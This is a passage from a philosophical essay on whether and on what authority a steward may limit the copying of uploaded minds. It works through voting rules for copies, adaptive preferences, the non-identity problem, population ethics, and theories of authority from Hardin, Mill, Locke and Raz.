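Only two of these arguments would count against every kind of resistance: that fitness is the same as worth, and that resistance must fail. Neither succeeds in that form. Hanson's defence of changing values comes closest, because it removes most of the reasons for favouring the first generation's tastes. But it is no reason to accept the end of conscious experience, or a future full of lives that the people living them would regret.

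If extra copies would be glad to exist, their good lives are a reason against strict limits on copying, but a much weaker reason against taxing it. Hanson preferred taxing copies to banning them, although he noted that such a tax takes from the poor and gives to the relatively rich if each copy counts as a person. Cultural drift is a reason not to protect every custom from failure, but a steward could protect a few things and leave people free to experiment with the rest.

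The objection about tyranny and decay applies most strongly to a worldwide power that nobody can revoke, and the objection about outside competitors applies most strongly to a permanent handicap. Both are weak against a small levy that lapses unless people vote to renew it. The drawback of such a levy is that selection would keep changing the voters.

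## What do descendants' wishes show once selection has shaped who is wishing?

Suppose a thousand uploads live under a steward that follows their wishes, and 990 want a limit on copying while 10 oppose it. While the steward deliberates, the 10 and their copies double in number every month, and the 990 make no copies. Nobody changes their mind, and every copy agrees with its original.

| Month | Supporters of the limit | Opponents | Share in favour |
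|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 10 | 99% |
| 3 | 990 | 80 | 93% |
| 6 | 990 | 640 | 61% |
| 7 | 990 | 1,280 | 44% |
| 12 | 990 | 40,960 | 2% |

If the steward holds a vote in the seventh month, the opponents win, though the limit would have passed comfortably a month earlier. A government can usually learn from a collapse in support for a policy, because people have tried the policy, heard new arguments or run into new circumstances, but this collapse shows only who made copies.

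Acting early helps only for a time. Suppose the steward limits each lineage's growth to 2% a year from the start. If opponents of the limit grow by 2% a year and supporters by 1%, the opponents become the majority after about 466 years and can repeal it.

### One vote for every living mind

The simplest way to serve people's wishes is to give every living mind one vote. If the steward does this, it drops the limit in month seven. The argument for this is serious, because every copy has to live under the rules. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) makes a similar argument about Emma, an imaginary AI whose mind resembles an ordinary adult human's. She is subject to laws and social rules but can't vote, own property or choose to sign a contract, although she seems to have the same interest in political participation as anyone else. An upload's claim is at least as strong, because she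 may remember voting as a human.

But this rule turns copying into a way to win elections. By month ten the 990 would face 10,240 opponents, and to keep their majority they would have to copy themselves until there were more than ten of each, which is what they wanted to prevent. Rich lineages could also buy power by paying for more copies, each with a vote. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) supports some rights for digital people but warns that other rights could make a takeover easier by giving them more legitimate power.

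It may not even be clear how many voters there are. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) point out in *Artificial Persons* that "one person, one vote" assumes that people are separate and easy to count. They are writing about possible AI citizens that could split into duplicates, merge again or return to a saved state, but uploads could do at least some of this too. If one upload became a thousand the day before an election and merged back into one the day after it, it would be hard to say whether a thousand citizens had voted.

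### Votes that copying cannot multiply

Another approach gives each original person one vote, however many copies she makes. The limit then has 99% support in month seven and every later month. The ten opponents have ten votes between them, so each of their 1,280 copies has 1/128 of a vote.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, suggest a rule like this, under which anyone who duplicates herself might have to share her voting power with her copies. They defend it by asking what people would accept if humans had the same abilities. If couples could pour garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes, governments would probably restrict how often they did it, perhaps by making parents post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs or by issuing a fixed number of permits. If humans could duplicate themselves, they would probably change their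 constitutions so that nobody could win an election by paying for the most "voting-clones". Shulman and Bostrom conclude that rules that would be acceptable for humans with these abilities may also be acceptable for digital minds that have them.

The result depends heavily on how copies share their lineage's vote. If an upload makes one copy and stops, but that copy keeps doubling until there are 1,024 of it, an equal split among all 1,025 minds leaves the original with about 0.1% of the vote, and selection now operates within the lineage. If a mind's vote instead splits in half each time it copies itself, the original permanently keeps half and the 1,024 share the other half. The halving rule therefore does much more to stop unequal copying from changing the result. It still needs a provision for deaths, because if votes lapse when people die, the types that survive longest will gain power.

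Halving the vote with each copying becomes harder to defend as copies grow apart. After thirty rounds, a mind has less than a billionth of a vote, although she may have little in common with the original and has as much at stake as anybody. Hanson suggested that large families of copies could easily find someone to represent them in a legislature. That works while the members think alike, but a copy who came to disagree with her family would have almost no say.

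In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argue that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate their creation. They warn that unregulated evolution would override the values of existing electorates in favour of whatever reproduces fastest in the very short run. They also suggest that society might give illegally mass-produced copies less political power than similar minds with a different origin, to reduce the incentive to make them.

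That may look like punishing people for how they were born. Bostrom and Shulman themselves propose that two minds that work alike and have the same experiences should have the same moral status, however they came into existence. They answer that equal status doesn't always require equal treatment, just as a hospital may give a life-saving treatment to the younger of two patients because she will benefit more. An exact copy may also remember deciding to make the illegal copies, whereas a child has no part in its parents' decision.

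They offer these ideas tentatively, but *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* argues that the list is too conservative because it adapts the spirit of human-rights declarations to a world where the concepts behind those declarations may no longer apply. For example, a mind assembled from the rented modules of three lineages might have no single original whose vote it could share.

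The steward can't avoid the choice by putting the voting rule itself to a vote. In month seven, a majority of minds would probably choose to count minds, and a majority of originals would choose to count originals.

### People who do not exist yet

A steward that tries to follow the wishes of everyone who will ever live also influences those wishes, because its decision about copying partly determines who will live. If the steward imposes a strict limit, most future people will approve of it. If it allows free copying, 98% of the population will be glad of that within a year. The steward can therefore cite the approval of a large majority of the resulting people for either policy.

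The steward could break the tie by adding up approval across both futures, but that would heavily favour the policy that produced more people. It could instead consult only the people who will exist whatever it decides. At the start, those are the original thousand, who favour the limit by 990 to 10. The copies would then have no say in the decision that created them, although they would have to live with the result.

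### What people would want if they knew more

Philosophers who think people's lives go well when they get what they want disagree about which wants count. One answer, which *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes, is that something is good for you if a version of yourself who knew all the relevant facts would advise you to want it. A steward could apply the same test to voting by asking how each upload would vote if she understood that free copying could push wages down to the lowest wage anyone would accept.

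Facts like this could change the result, especially because copies of one person will tend to react the same way. By month seven, each of the ten original opponents has become 128 minds. If learning about wages changes the minds of one original and all her copies, the limit still fails by 1,152 votes to 1,118. If it changes the minds of two originals and all their copies, the limit passes by 1,246 to 1,024.

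Information can't settle a difference in taste. An upload who knows exactly what free copying will do and still wants more copies of herself isn't making a mistake, and as she copies herself, more people will share her taste. She might also learn that the taste is common only because people who have it copy themselves. That would explain why so many people agree with her, but it wouldn't give her a reason to abandon the taste. The steward would still have to decide whether to count each copy's wishes separately or count each original person only once.

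This approach also makes it easy for the steward to substitute its own opinion, because it has to work out what somebody would want in circumstances she has never been in. With uploads, the steward could test this directly by copying a volunteer, letting the copy study the question for a year, and asking it how it would vote. But after that year, the copy might no longer speak for the volunteer.

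### Is contentment good evidence?

Since votes are hard to count, the steward might look instead at how people's lives are going. If almost everybody is content, selection may seem to have done no harm.

Suppose 100 uploads do the same exhausting job. Ten think the life is worth living, and they copy themselves so that their number doubles every month. The other 90 disagree and make no copies. After seven months the share of workers who endorse the life has risen from 10% to 93%, although the job hasn't changed. The most willing lawyers in Hanson's labour market spread the same way.

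The 93% may be right about their own lives. Some people love hard work, and a life full of it could be very good for them. But selection favours anyone who endorses the life enough to copy herself, whether she enjoys the work or is miserable and thinks that misery builds character.

A short formula shows how much a report of contentment is worth as evidence:

odds that the life is good, after the report = odds before × (chance of the report if the life is good ÷ chance of the report if it is bad)

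Suppose that before selection, 90% of people with good lives and 30% of people with bad lives say they are content. An observer who thinks someone's life is equally likely to be good or bad should become 75% confident that it is good when that person says they are content. If selection raises the two figures to 99% and 95%, the same report should raise the observer's confidence from 50% to only 51%.

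Complaints lose much less of their value as evidence. With these figures, a complaint multiplies the odds that a life is bad by seven before selection and by five afterwards. A steward should therefore give the few workers who complain more weight than their numbers would suggest. It would also have to ensure that complaints could reach it, because an employer could delete a worker who began to object and reload her from a copy saved when she was happier. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the possibility of a right to leave certain conditions permanently, with a ban on reloading copies against their wishes.

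Consent has the same weakness as contentment. Bostrom and Shulman argue that AIs able to give informed consent shouldn't have to work without it, but that consent doesn't reliably protect even AIs as capable as human adults. If employers want compliant workers, one unusually compliant individual could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass whose members had all agreed to the work. Bostrom and Shulman would also want any AI that can judge its own creation to be likely to approve of having been created. But they don't think its approval is enough, and would avoid making any mind whose life will probably be miserable.

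The steward could look for better evidence than surveys. It could give a random group of workers a shorter day and see whether their reports changed. With permission, it could also wake backups of some of the 90 who refused to copy themselves, let them do the job for a month, and compare their experience with the workers'. The backups would judge the job by their own tastes, so disagreement wouldn't prove the workers wrong. But if both groups dreaded the same hours, the workers' general contentment would be much less reassuring.

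### The fox and the grapes

The fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour had already given philosophers a reason to distrust contentment. Jon Elster calls a want that has shrunk to fit what is available an "adaptive preference". In *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter of a book from 1983, he asks why a just society should aim to satisfy people's wants if the available options have shaped those wants. The fox no longer wants the grapes, so keeping them from him seems to do him no harm, but he stopped wanting them only because he was sure he couldn't have them.

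Elster also objects that if people's wants could adapt without limit, any policy would satisfy them, so the aim of satisfying wants would not help a government choose between policies. The fox would still have been better off with the grapes, even though he had stopped wanting them.

Selection produces contentment in a different way. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that in Elster's account, a person unconsciously adapts her wants because it is painful to want what she can't have. In the voting example, nobody's wants change. The uploads who love long dinners still love them, and the workers who outnumber them may never have cared for dinner. The fox might find that he liked the grapes if he got them, but a worker given a long dinner might simply be bored.

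So the steward can't assume that the workers are deceiving themselves or secretly long for something they have lost. But Elster's question still applies to the steward's own reasoning. The workers are a majority because nobody limited copying. If the steward cites their satisfaction as evidence that no limit was needed, it is relying on a result of the decision it is trying to justify.

Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, points out that one can satisfy people's preferences by changing either the world or the preferences, and argues that changing the preferences is sometimes right. Unequal copying adds a third way, changing who exists to have preferences. It can raise the share of satisfied people without changing any dissatisfied person.

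### Who is wronged?

Suppose competitive selection has finished, and the world is full of conscious workers whose lives are narrow but worth living. Earlier generations could have prevented this by limiting copying, but it is hard to say whom they wronged by not doing so. Most of the workers would never have existed under a limit, so they can't say that its absence made them worse off.

This is a version of the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes Parfit's example of a community that uses up its natural resources. People are slightly better off for two centuries, and then the quality of life falls sharply. A different policy would have changed when people conceived their children, and a child conceived even a moment later would probably have been somebody else. The people who live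 after the decline therefore exist only because of the policy that impoverished them. If their lives are worth living and an act can be wrong only if it is bad for someone, the community seems to have done nothing wrong, which is hard to believe.

Gregory Kavka's example is closer to a market in copies. A couple accepts $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over at birth to a rich man as a slave. The child's life is hard but worth living, and without the contract this child would almost certainly never have existed. Most people think the couple did something outrageous, but the contract did not make the child worse off.

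Copying makes part of the non-identity problem easier. Parents who refused Kavka's contract would probably have had a different child, but a lender who copies the contract lawyer to work for $25 a day could have made the same copy and charged her less for the hardware. If the lender would still have made a profit, the copy can complain about her terms in the ordinary way. She can't say that she would have been better off if the lender had instead copied someone who enjoyed long dinners. The non-identity problem therefore does more to excuse a policy that decides which lineages grow than to excuse the mistreatment of a particular copy.

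The 990 in the example can complain about the policy itself, because they exist whether or not there is a limit, and they are worse off if free copying pushes their wages below what they can live on. The philosopher David Heyd, who accepts that people can't be wronged by choices on which their existence depends, makes a similar point about someone who buries broken glass in a wood before conceiving a child. Even if doing so changes which child they have, the glass may still cut a neighbour's child. But this objection weakens as the original generation dies out, and workers born ten thousand years later couldn't make it.

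The same reasoning protects a steward that imposes a limit, because the workers it prevents never exist and so have no complaint either. If only harm to particular people counts, the steward should mainly consider the original thousand, most of whom want the limit. Whether they have the right to bind later generations is a separate question.

### Many minds that want little

Some philosophers accept that choices like the community's are not wrong. More of them reject the idea that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone. They compare outcomes regardless of who lives in them. A steward that does this could judge a world of narrow lives to be worse than a world of richer ones, even if nobody in the narrow world has a complaint. But if it compares outcomes by counting satisfied wishes, it may reach the opposite conclusion.

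Suppose the steward has $1 million a day. An upload's hardware costs $20 a day, and people who love long dinners need another $80 a day to be satisfied. The money will support 10,000 of them, or 50,000 workers who want nothing beyond their hardware and their work. Even if each dinner-lover's life counts for three times as much as a worker's, the workers' total is higher, at 50,000 to 30,000. Selection already tends to favour people with cheap tastes, because they can afford more copies, so a steward that maximised this total would speed up the process it was meant to watch.

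Parfit called an extreme version of this result the "repugnant conclusion". If the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being, a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives.

Designed minds could have even stranger wishes. Shulman and Bostrom imagine one that wishes for at least fourteen stars to exist, or for somebody to press a certain red button once. Some philosophers exclude unreasonable wishes, such as an obsession with counting blades of grass. Others count a wish only if the person also wants to have it. These tests would rule out the red button but might not rule out much else. A worker who loves her work and is glad that she does would easily pass, as would minds designed to want love, knowledge and friendship, which their designers could satisfy in virtual reality with few resources.

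*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom treat two kinds of claim as one. A single mind might have a stronger claim than a human because it gets more well-being from the same resources, or many minds might together outweigh humans because there are more of them. The workers' claim is mostly of the second kind, since no single worker needs the $80 more than the person who wants dinner. Anyone who doubts that many small benefits can outweigh one large one has a reason to resist the workers' claim.

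Ranking populations by their average well-being avoids the repugnant conclusion and would favour the dinner-lovers. But it also implies that a couple shouldn't have a very happy child if everyone else is even happier. Another theory sets a critical level, and each life adds to the total only the amount by which it exceeds that level. If a dinner-lover's life scores 3, a worker's scores 1 and the critical level is 0.6, the dinner-lovers' total is 24,000 and the workers' is 20,000.

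However, the theory implies that adding miserable people can be better than adding a larger number of people whose lives are worth living, which few people can accept. With the same critical level, adding 1,000 people whose lives score 0.3, and are therefore worth living, lowers the total by 300. Adding 100 people whose lives score −1, and are worse than no life at all, lowers it by only 160.

Other philosophers consider values such as fairness, human flourishing and the interests of people who already exist, alongside total well-being. This fits the worry about value erosion better, because a world without play could be worse in one respect even if it contained more satisfied wishes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that supporters of such theories haven't said how to weigh these considerations, so nobody can test what the theories imply. A steward would have to choose the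 weights itself or ask people to choose them, and if it asked people, it would again need to decide whom to ask.

The steward could also stop trying to maximise satisfaction. The political philosopher John Rawls thought that a just state should distribute things that are useful for almost any plan of life, such as liberties, opportunities and income, and should not weigh citizens' claims by how strongly they want things. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar add that the state should not inspect how people feel about what they receive. On this view, people who are easily satisfied would have no greater claim than anyone else, and the steward would have less need to measure contentment. But if every copy received a full share, a lineage could still get more by making more copies, so the steward would also need something like Shulman and Bostrom's bonds or quotas.

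Because these theories disagree sharply, Shulman and Bostrom recommend a compromise. They consider giving 99.99% of resources to digital minds that are very efficient at producing well-being, and 0.01% to humans. For someone who cares only about total well-being, this is almost as good as giving the efficient minds everything. Humans might find it at least 90% as good as keeping everything for themselves, because digital minds would make the world so much richer. A steward could likewise set aside a small share for people who love long dinners.

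Shulman and Bostrom admit that such a bargain is easier to design than to keep. Before the workers multiply, both sides have a reason to agree to it. Afterwards, the workers could use the reserved share to make additional contented copies, and a steward that only added up satisfied wishes would have to let them.

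## On what authority could a steward resist selection?

A steward that knew which future was best would still need some right to impose it on people who wanted a different one. A difficult case helps test where that right might come from. In a world of a million uploads, one of them, Ruth, gives up her leisure and copies herself, while the rest keep theirs. Her lineage doubles every month. She coerces nobody, her copies support themselves, and all of them are glad to exist. At the start, unclaimed sites have room for another billion uploads.

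| Month | Ruth's lineage | Share of the population | Unclaimed sites left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0001% | 100% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% | almost 100% |
| 17 | 131,072 | 12% | almost 100% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 51% | 99.9% |
| 25 | 34 million | 97% | 97% |
| 29 | 537 million | 99.8% | 46% |
| 30 | 1 billion | 99.9% | none |

Most of the others want the steward to limit copying, and Ruth does not.

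An article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates three senses of authority: a government may be justified in using force to carry out its orders, its orders may create duties for its subjects, and it may have a right to rule that its subjects owe it a duty to respect. Someone who takes a drunk friend's car keys is probably justified, but the friend doesn't acquire a duty to follow that person's other instructions. Likewise, the steward could be justified in refusing to start Ruth's copies even if Ruth had no duty to obey it, in which case she would do nothing wrong by looking for a way around the limit.

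### Restraint that people agree to

In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the biologist Garrett Hardin imagined a pasture open to everyone. A herdsman who adds a cow keeps all the profit, while all the herdsmen share the damage from the extra grazing. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding cows until the grass is gone. Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected", such as taxes and parking fines.

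Copying can work in the same way. Suppose each copy brings its maker $10 a day but costs the million uploads a total of $30 a day in higher rents. The maker's own share of that cost is a fraction of a cent, so she goes ahead. If every upload makes a copy, each gains $10 a day and loses $30. A steward that enforced a limit would be carrying out a bargain that everybody preferred, and it could hold people to the limit if they agreed to it and then cheated.

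Hardin also explained why an appeal to people's consciences wouldn't be enough. Some people would respond by having fewer children, and the children of those who didn't would make up more of the next generation. This holds whether children get their restraint from genes or from upbringing. An upload's copies would start with the original's whole conscience, or lack of one, so voluntary restraint would disappear much faster among uploads.

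Agreement also supports Bostrom's case for collecting money from everyone who wants leisure to survive.

Neither argument applies to Ruth, because she wants the copies themselves and isn't stuck in a race she would like to end. Hardin asks only for a majority, so the others could outvote her, but an outvoted herdsman at least gets a healthier pasture in return, while Ruth would get nothing she wants. In a 1969 reply to Hardin, Beryl Crowe argued that people can compromise when their interests conflict but find it much harder when their values do, because giving way then feels like betraying their own side.

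Crowe also thought that a modern state couldn't keep up coercion against the active resistance of about a tenth of its people. Ruth's lineage passes that share in month 17. But a steward that controlled the hardware might not need anyone's cooperation, so it could keep enforcing a rule long after a human government would have had to give in. It would then be free of one of the ordinary checks on governments that have lost their right to rule.

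The others could try paying Ruth to make fewer copies. If each copy is worth $20 a day to her and costs them $30, they could pay her $25 a day not to make it, and everyone would be better off. But if each copy is worth $50 to her, paying her enough would cost them more than the copy does. Payments would also encourage people to claim they wanted a million copies just to be paid not to make them.

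### Harm to other people

A steward doesn't need Ruth's agreement to protect others from her. John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), held that society may punish or restrain people only for conduct that damages the interests of others. By that standard, the steward may argue with Ruth about giving up her own evenings, or avoid her company, but it can't make her rest.

Copying does affect others, but Mill didn't think every loss justifies interference. Someone who wins a job or comes top in an examination disappoints the other candidates, but Mill gave them no right to protection unless the winner used force, fraud or treachery. Ruth uses none of these. Later in the same chapter, however, Mill wrote that having more than a very few children in an overcrowded country, and so driving down pay, is "a serious offence" against everyone who lives by their wages.

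The two passages are consistent if the general interest decides which losses count. Mill tolerated competition for jobs because he thought mankind gained from it, but he thought workers as a whole lost when parents added more workers to a crowded country. This gives the steward a case against Ruth if her copies push down wages that others depend on. The case is weaker if the general interest includes the copies, who are glad to be alive. It hardly applies if AI does most of the work and the others live on their investments.

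Taking unclaimed resources can cause a different kind of harm. Locke, in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), argued that a man who gathers acorns in a wood owns them because he has mixed his labour with them. Locke added that the man doesn't need everybody's permission, since he would starve waiting for it. But the argument assumes there is "enough, and as good, left in common for others".

Exponential growth makes this condition hard to apply. In month 29 each of Ruth's copies still meets it, because hundreds of millions of sites remain for other people, but a month later there are none. Hardin observed that the morality of an act depends on the state of the system at the time. A plainsman in an almost empty West could kill a bison, eat only the tongue and leave the rest without meaningful waste. Ruth's first copy similarly leaves plenty of sites for others, but her billionth does not.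 The steward would therefore have to apply Locke's condition to the growth of the whole lineage, because no single copy breaks it until the end.

The steward would also have to decide who the "others" are. If every copy has an equal claim to what remains, Ruth's lineage is entitled to nearly all of it. If the steward instead gives each of the original million an equal claim, each gets a thousand sites, and Ruth fills hers in ten months. After that she has to buy sites from people willing to sell. Locke didn't propose equal division, and it privileges the first generation over anyone born later. Still, it lets the steward restrain Ruth without her consent and without judging how she lives.

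If she buys all her sites fairly and nobody's wages fall, harm is no longer a sufficient reason for the steward to resist. The others would then become a tiny minority without losing anything they owned. They might reasonably fear for their votes and their property, but the steward would need evidence of a real threat to either. Mill warned that governments abuse the power to prevent crime more easily than the power to punish it, because almost any legitimate freedom can be said to make some crime easier.

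### A mandate from the founders

Suppose that before anyone made a copy, all million uploads, including Ruth, told the steward to preserve leisure and gave it the power to limit copying. Their mandate would authorize the steward to act within its terms, and it would bind everyone who agreed to it. The usual objection is that founders have no right to bind people who come later.

Copying weakens this objection, because each of Ruth's copies remembers giving her word. A child born under a constitution had no part in writing it, but a copy who borrowed money as Ruth could hardly escape the debt by saying she was a new person. Ruth's promise about copying might pass to the copy in the same way.

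However, Mill doubted that people can bind even themselves forever. He approved of laws that refuse to enforce contracts in which people sell themselves into slavery, because the seller gives up all later use of the freedom that was the reason for respecting his choice. He added that people should perhaps have some liberty to withdraw from any agreement that isn't about money. If Ruth can't irrevocably bind herself, the founders can hardly bind a mind that will first wake up ten thousand years later.

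Mill thought that someone who breaks a promise owes something to those who relied on it. If the others spent their savings on long dinners because Ruth had agreed not to outgrow them, she could still change her mind, but she would owe them fair warning and possibly compensation. That obligation would support a delay before she started copying herself, and maybe a charge, but not a permanent ban.

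The founders could try to avoid the problem by giving every new mind a deep wish to obey the mandate, as Bostrom suggests for settlers in distant colonies. Everyone would then consent, but the founders would have built in that consent, so it would be poor evidence that the mandate deserved it.

A mandate is easier to defend if it protects later people's ability to choose. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), the philosopher Will MacAskill draws an analogy with the US Constitutional Convention: he would lock in a process of deliberation that leaves room for experiments, rather than a particular outcome. Ruth's fellow founders could, for example, require a year of public debate before any change to the copying rules, or set aside some of the unclaimed sites for people not yet born. But they would still have to decide who takes part, and if every copy counts as a participant, Ruth's lineage controls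 the process from month 20.

The founders would also be deciding for later people if they left no instructions. Hardin complained that people judge reforms as if doing nothing were not also an action with bad effects. Without a limit, someone who first wakes in the fourth year will find every site taken and 99.9% of the population descended from one person. She will have had no more say in that than she would have had in a constitution. If founders do wrong by closing off later people's options, they can do so whether or not they write a mandate.

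### Helping people follow their own reasons

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority, the service conception, doesn't depend on consent. *The Service Conception* (Kirby 2017) sets out three conditions for an authority to be legitimate over someone. Following its orders must bring her actions more in line with the reasons that already apply to her than not following them would. The matter must be one where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for herself. Finally, the authority must base its orders on its own attempt to weigh her reasons.

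Suppose Ruth wants to make a thousand copies of herself who can all afford to stay switched on. The steward knows the plans of every other lineage, which Ruth doesn't, and can see that rents will rise until only 600 of her copies could pay. If she obeys a limit of 600, she comes closer to her goal. The steward would have similar authority over people caught in a race they want to end, since each of them has a reason to hold back if the rest do.

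The steward has this authority over particular people, though, and Ruth may not be one of them. That depends on which reasons apply to her. If they come only from her own wants, a limit that protects other people's dinners does nothing for her, and she isn't bound by it. But Raz thinks reasons come from what is really valuable, and that people can have reasons they don't know about. Ruth might then have a reason to stop at ten copies, because of what the others would lose, even if she sincerely denied it. The theory could give the steward a great deal of authority over her, but only if the steward is right about what is valuable, which she disputes.

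Kirby asks whether the subject must also believe that the authority meets the conditions. Raz wrote in 2006 that an authority's legitimacy must be knowable to its subjects, since otherwise they couldn't rely on it to improve how they act. Elsewhere, according to Kirby, Raz defends governments that act on true beliefs about the good even when some citizens hold false ones. Kirby concludes that Raz has to choose between these positions. If belief is necessary, people always act on their own judgement, including their judgement about whom to obey, but the government has no authority over those who honestly doubt it.

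Selection makes a belief requirement unstable. Suppose some uploads trust the steward and keep to its limit on copying, while others doubt it and so are free to copy themselves. The doubters multiply and their copies inherit the doubt, until the steward has authority over hardly anybody. Trust would disappear just as conscience does in Hardin's argument. Without the requirement, the steward could claim authority over people who had no way to check the claim, as would often happen if it were much cleverer than they were. It could earn some trust by publishing forecasts, such as the one about rents, and letting people see how they turned out.

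Under Raz's condition about deciding for oneself, part of Ruth's life is outside the steward's authority in any case. Raz values people partly creating their own projects and commitments, so the steward couldn't order Ruth to take her evenings off, even if she would be happier that way.

Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that the benefits of obeying someone are the wrong kind of reason for that person's authority. You might get richer by obeying a neighbour who understands investments, but that gives her no right to issue orders. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's main test doesn't capture what makes a democratic government legitimate. People can care about having a say in a rule as well as whether it is wise, and a steward that was always right might still give them no say.

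Others think that political authority requires a special bond between rulers and ruled. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), considers whether consent or membership of a community could create one. Kirby reads Raz as giving consent only a small role, since it can give authority to a government that almost passes his test but not to one that clearly fails. On that reading, a steward could not rely mainly on its founding mandate.

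### A better future, whatever people want

The steward might instead appeal directly to what is good. If a world with play and friendship is far better than a world of work, perhaps that is reason enough to protect it. On this basis, the steward could take any measure that did more good than harm, and its authority would bind everyone. It could even overrule all one million original uploads if they were wrong.

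Liberals object that a government shouldn't impose a view of the good life that its citizens reasonably dispute. Ruth's copies find their work absorbing and don't miss long dinners. A steward that held them to the standard of people who value such dinners would treat them much as a state with an official religion treats unbelievers. Mill opposed a general state education, which he called "a mere contrivance for moulding people to be exactly like one another". A steward that chose which minds could exist would have far more power to make people alike than any school has.

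Moral disagreement also tends to grow with the stakes. Carlsmith quotes Scott Alexander's observation that most moral systems agree about everyday cases, such as giving to charity or stealing from the poor, because people designed them to fit those cases. Taken to extremes, the same systems lead to very different worlds. Most people would agree that a tired worker should have the evening off, but they might not agree about how to use a billion sites for a million years. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with perfect experiences inside a machine, while others think that losing touch with reality would ruin everything.

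Enough reflection might lead people to the same values. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers the idea that, under the right conditions, even a global dictator would work out what makes the future valuable and pursue it. A surprising number of its early readers believed this. In the interview with Wiblin, MacAskill is much more doubtful. He thinks any single actor probably has the wrong moral view, even after reflecting, and that people with total power reflect badly because nobody argues with them as an equal. A steward might listen better than a dictator, but somebody would have chosen its initial values. MacAskill notes that a handful of AI companies make such choices now.

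The appeal to the good is most convincing where people disagree least. If Ruth's new copies were not conscious, the steward could refuse to start them without overriding any copy's view of the good life. Ruth would lose something more like a factory than a family. In the test case, though, the copies are conscious and glad to exist. The steward would have to argue that their lives are good but less good than the lives they displace, and a liberal would say that a government should not enforce that judgement.

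### The freedom to have children

Ruth could also answer all these arguments by saying that the size of her family is nobody else's concern. According to Hardin, about thirty nations agreed in 1967 that decisions about family size "must irrevocably rest with the family itself". He rejected this, arguing that a society can't combine unlimited freedom to have children with an equal right for every child to share in common resources. But several twentieth-century governments sterilised people against their will, often in the name of the common good, and that history is a strong reason to keep the state out of such decisions.

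Much of the case for reproductive freedom concerns people's bodies. A government that limits births may have to inspect, medicate or operate on people, or force them to end pregnancies. A limit on copying needs none of this, because the steward can decline to license the hardware. Another part is that raising children is among the most important things people do. That supports Ruth's claim to some copies, but hardly her claim to a billion, since no parent has ever been able to have that many children. If each original upload could have ten copies, counting copies of copies, Ruth would still have a large family by human standards.

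Mill didn't regard having children as a purely private act. He thought people should be free in their own affairs, but not free to do as they like with somebody else's life on the pretext that it is part of their own. He called it a crime against a child to create it without at least the ordinary chances of a desirable life. He also defended laws that forbade couples to marry unless they could support a family, although he left open whether such laws were wise. Ruth's copies are happy and solvent, so they would pass both tests. Rules about solvency would mainly stop poorer uploads, who may already have the least to spend on copies.

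The kind of limit matters as well as the number. A cap that applies equally to everyone would hold Ruth's lineage to eleven people without judging her character or theirs. A ban on copying people who dislike leisure would imply that her kind of person shouldn't exist, and the steward would have to inspect minds to enforce it. In his essay, Hardin comes uncomfortably close to this when he asks how a welfare state should deal with a family, religion, race or class that has many children to gain power.

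The objections about bodies apply fully to enhanced humans, who still have babies. Limiting how many they have would also achieve much less, because no human family can double in size every month.

### Refusing to create a mind, and ending one

In month 0 the steward can keep Ruth's lineage small by refusing to start new copies. The people it prevents never exist, so it wrongs none of them. By month 20 the lineage has more than a million living members. Deleting them to restore the balance would be mass killing, and rewriting them against their will to love leisure would be an assault on each of them. Neither preventing harm to others nor the founders' mandate could justify these acts, because the members have attacked nobody and no founder had the right to consent to either on their behalf. Someone who cared only about the total amount of good might justify them, which is a reason not to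 let a steward act on that ground alone.

A steward that waits therefore loses its most defensible option. It can still stop further copying, tax the lineage or reserve sites for others, but it has to accept the people who already exist. This is a reason to act early, but early action is dangerous because it rests on predictions about people who have done nothing wrong. A ban on creating power-maximisers, which Carlsmith (2025) discusses in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, would have the same drawback.

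With software, the line between preventing a life and ending one isn't always obvious. Suppose Ruth has saved a file of herself that nobody has started. If she is still running, deleting the file prevents a possible copy without ending anyone's life. If she has been switched off and the file is all that remains of her, deleting it kills her. A limit on computing power can also do either. It prevents new copies if it applies to new hardware, but it ends lives if existing members of the lineage can't renew their leases. The steward could avoid this by guaranteeing that everyone already running may continue to run.

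People may also want to alter themselves. Mill thought a bystander may pull a man back from an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, since the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the danger is uncertain and the man understands it, he should be free to cross. By this standard, the steward should make sure an upload knows what she is doing before she removes her taste for leisure, and then let her do it. An edit that left her unable to refuse an employer's orders would be different, because it resembles the slave contract Mill would not enforce.

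### Measures the steward can take back

A steward might prefer milder measures to a permanent cap, but Mill's argument about taxes suggests that some of these need just as much authority. He held that a tax meant only to make something harder to get is justified only if a ban would be, because it differs from a ban only in degree and is a ban for anyone who can't afford it. But governments have to raise revenue, and he thought they should tax the things that people can most easily do without. A steward that needed money for courts and inspectors could therefore tax copying without claiming a right to forbid it, as long as it set the rate to raise money and not to drive copiers out of business.

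Requiring records is even less intrusive. Mill accepted that shops selling poison might have to write down the buyer's name, the amount and the purpose, because this hardly troubles honest customers. A register of copies would show how fast each lineage was growing without preventing anyone from making more copies.

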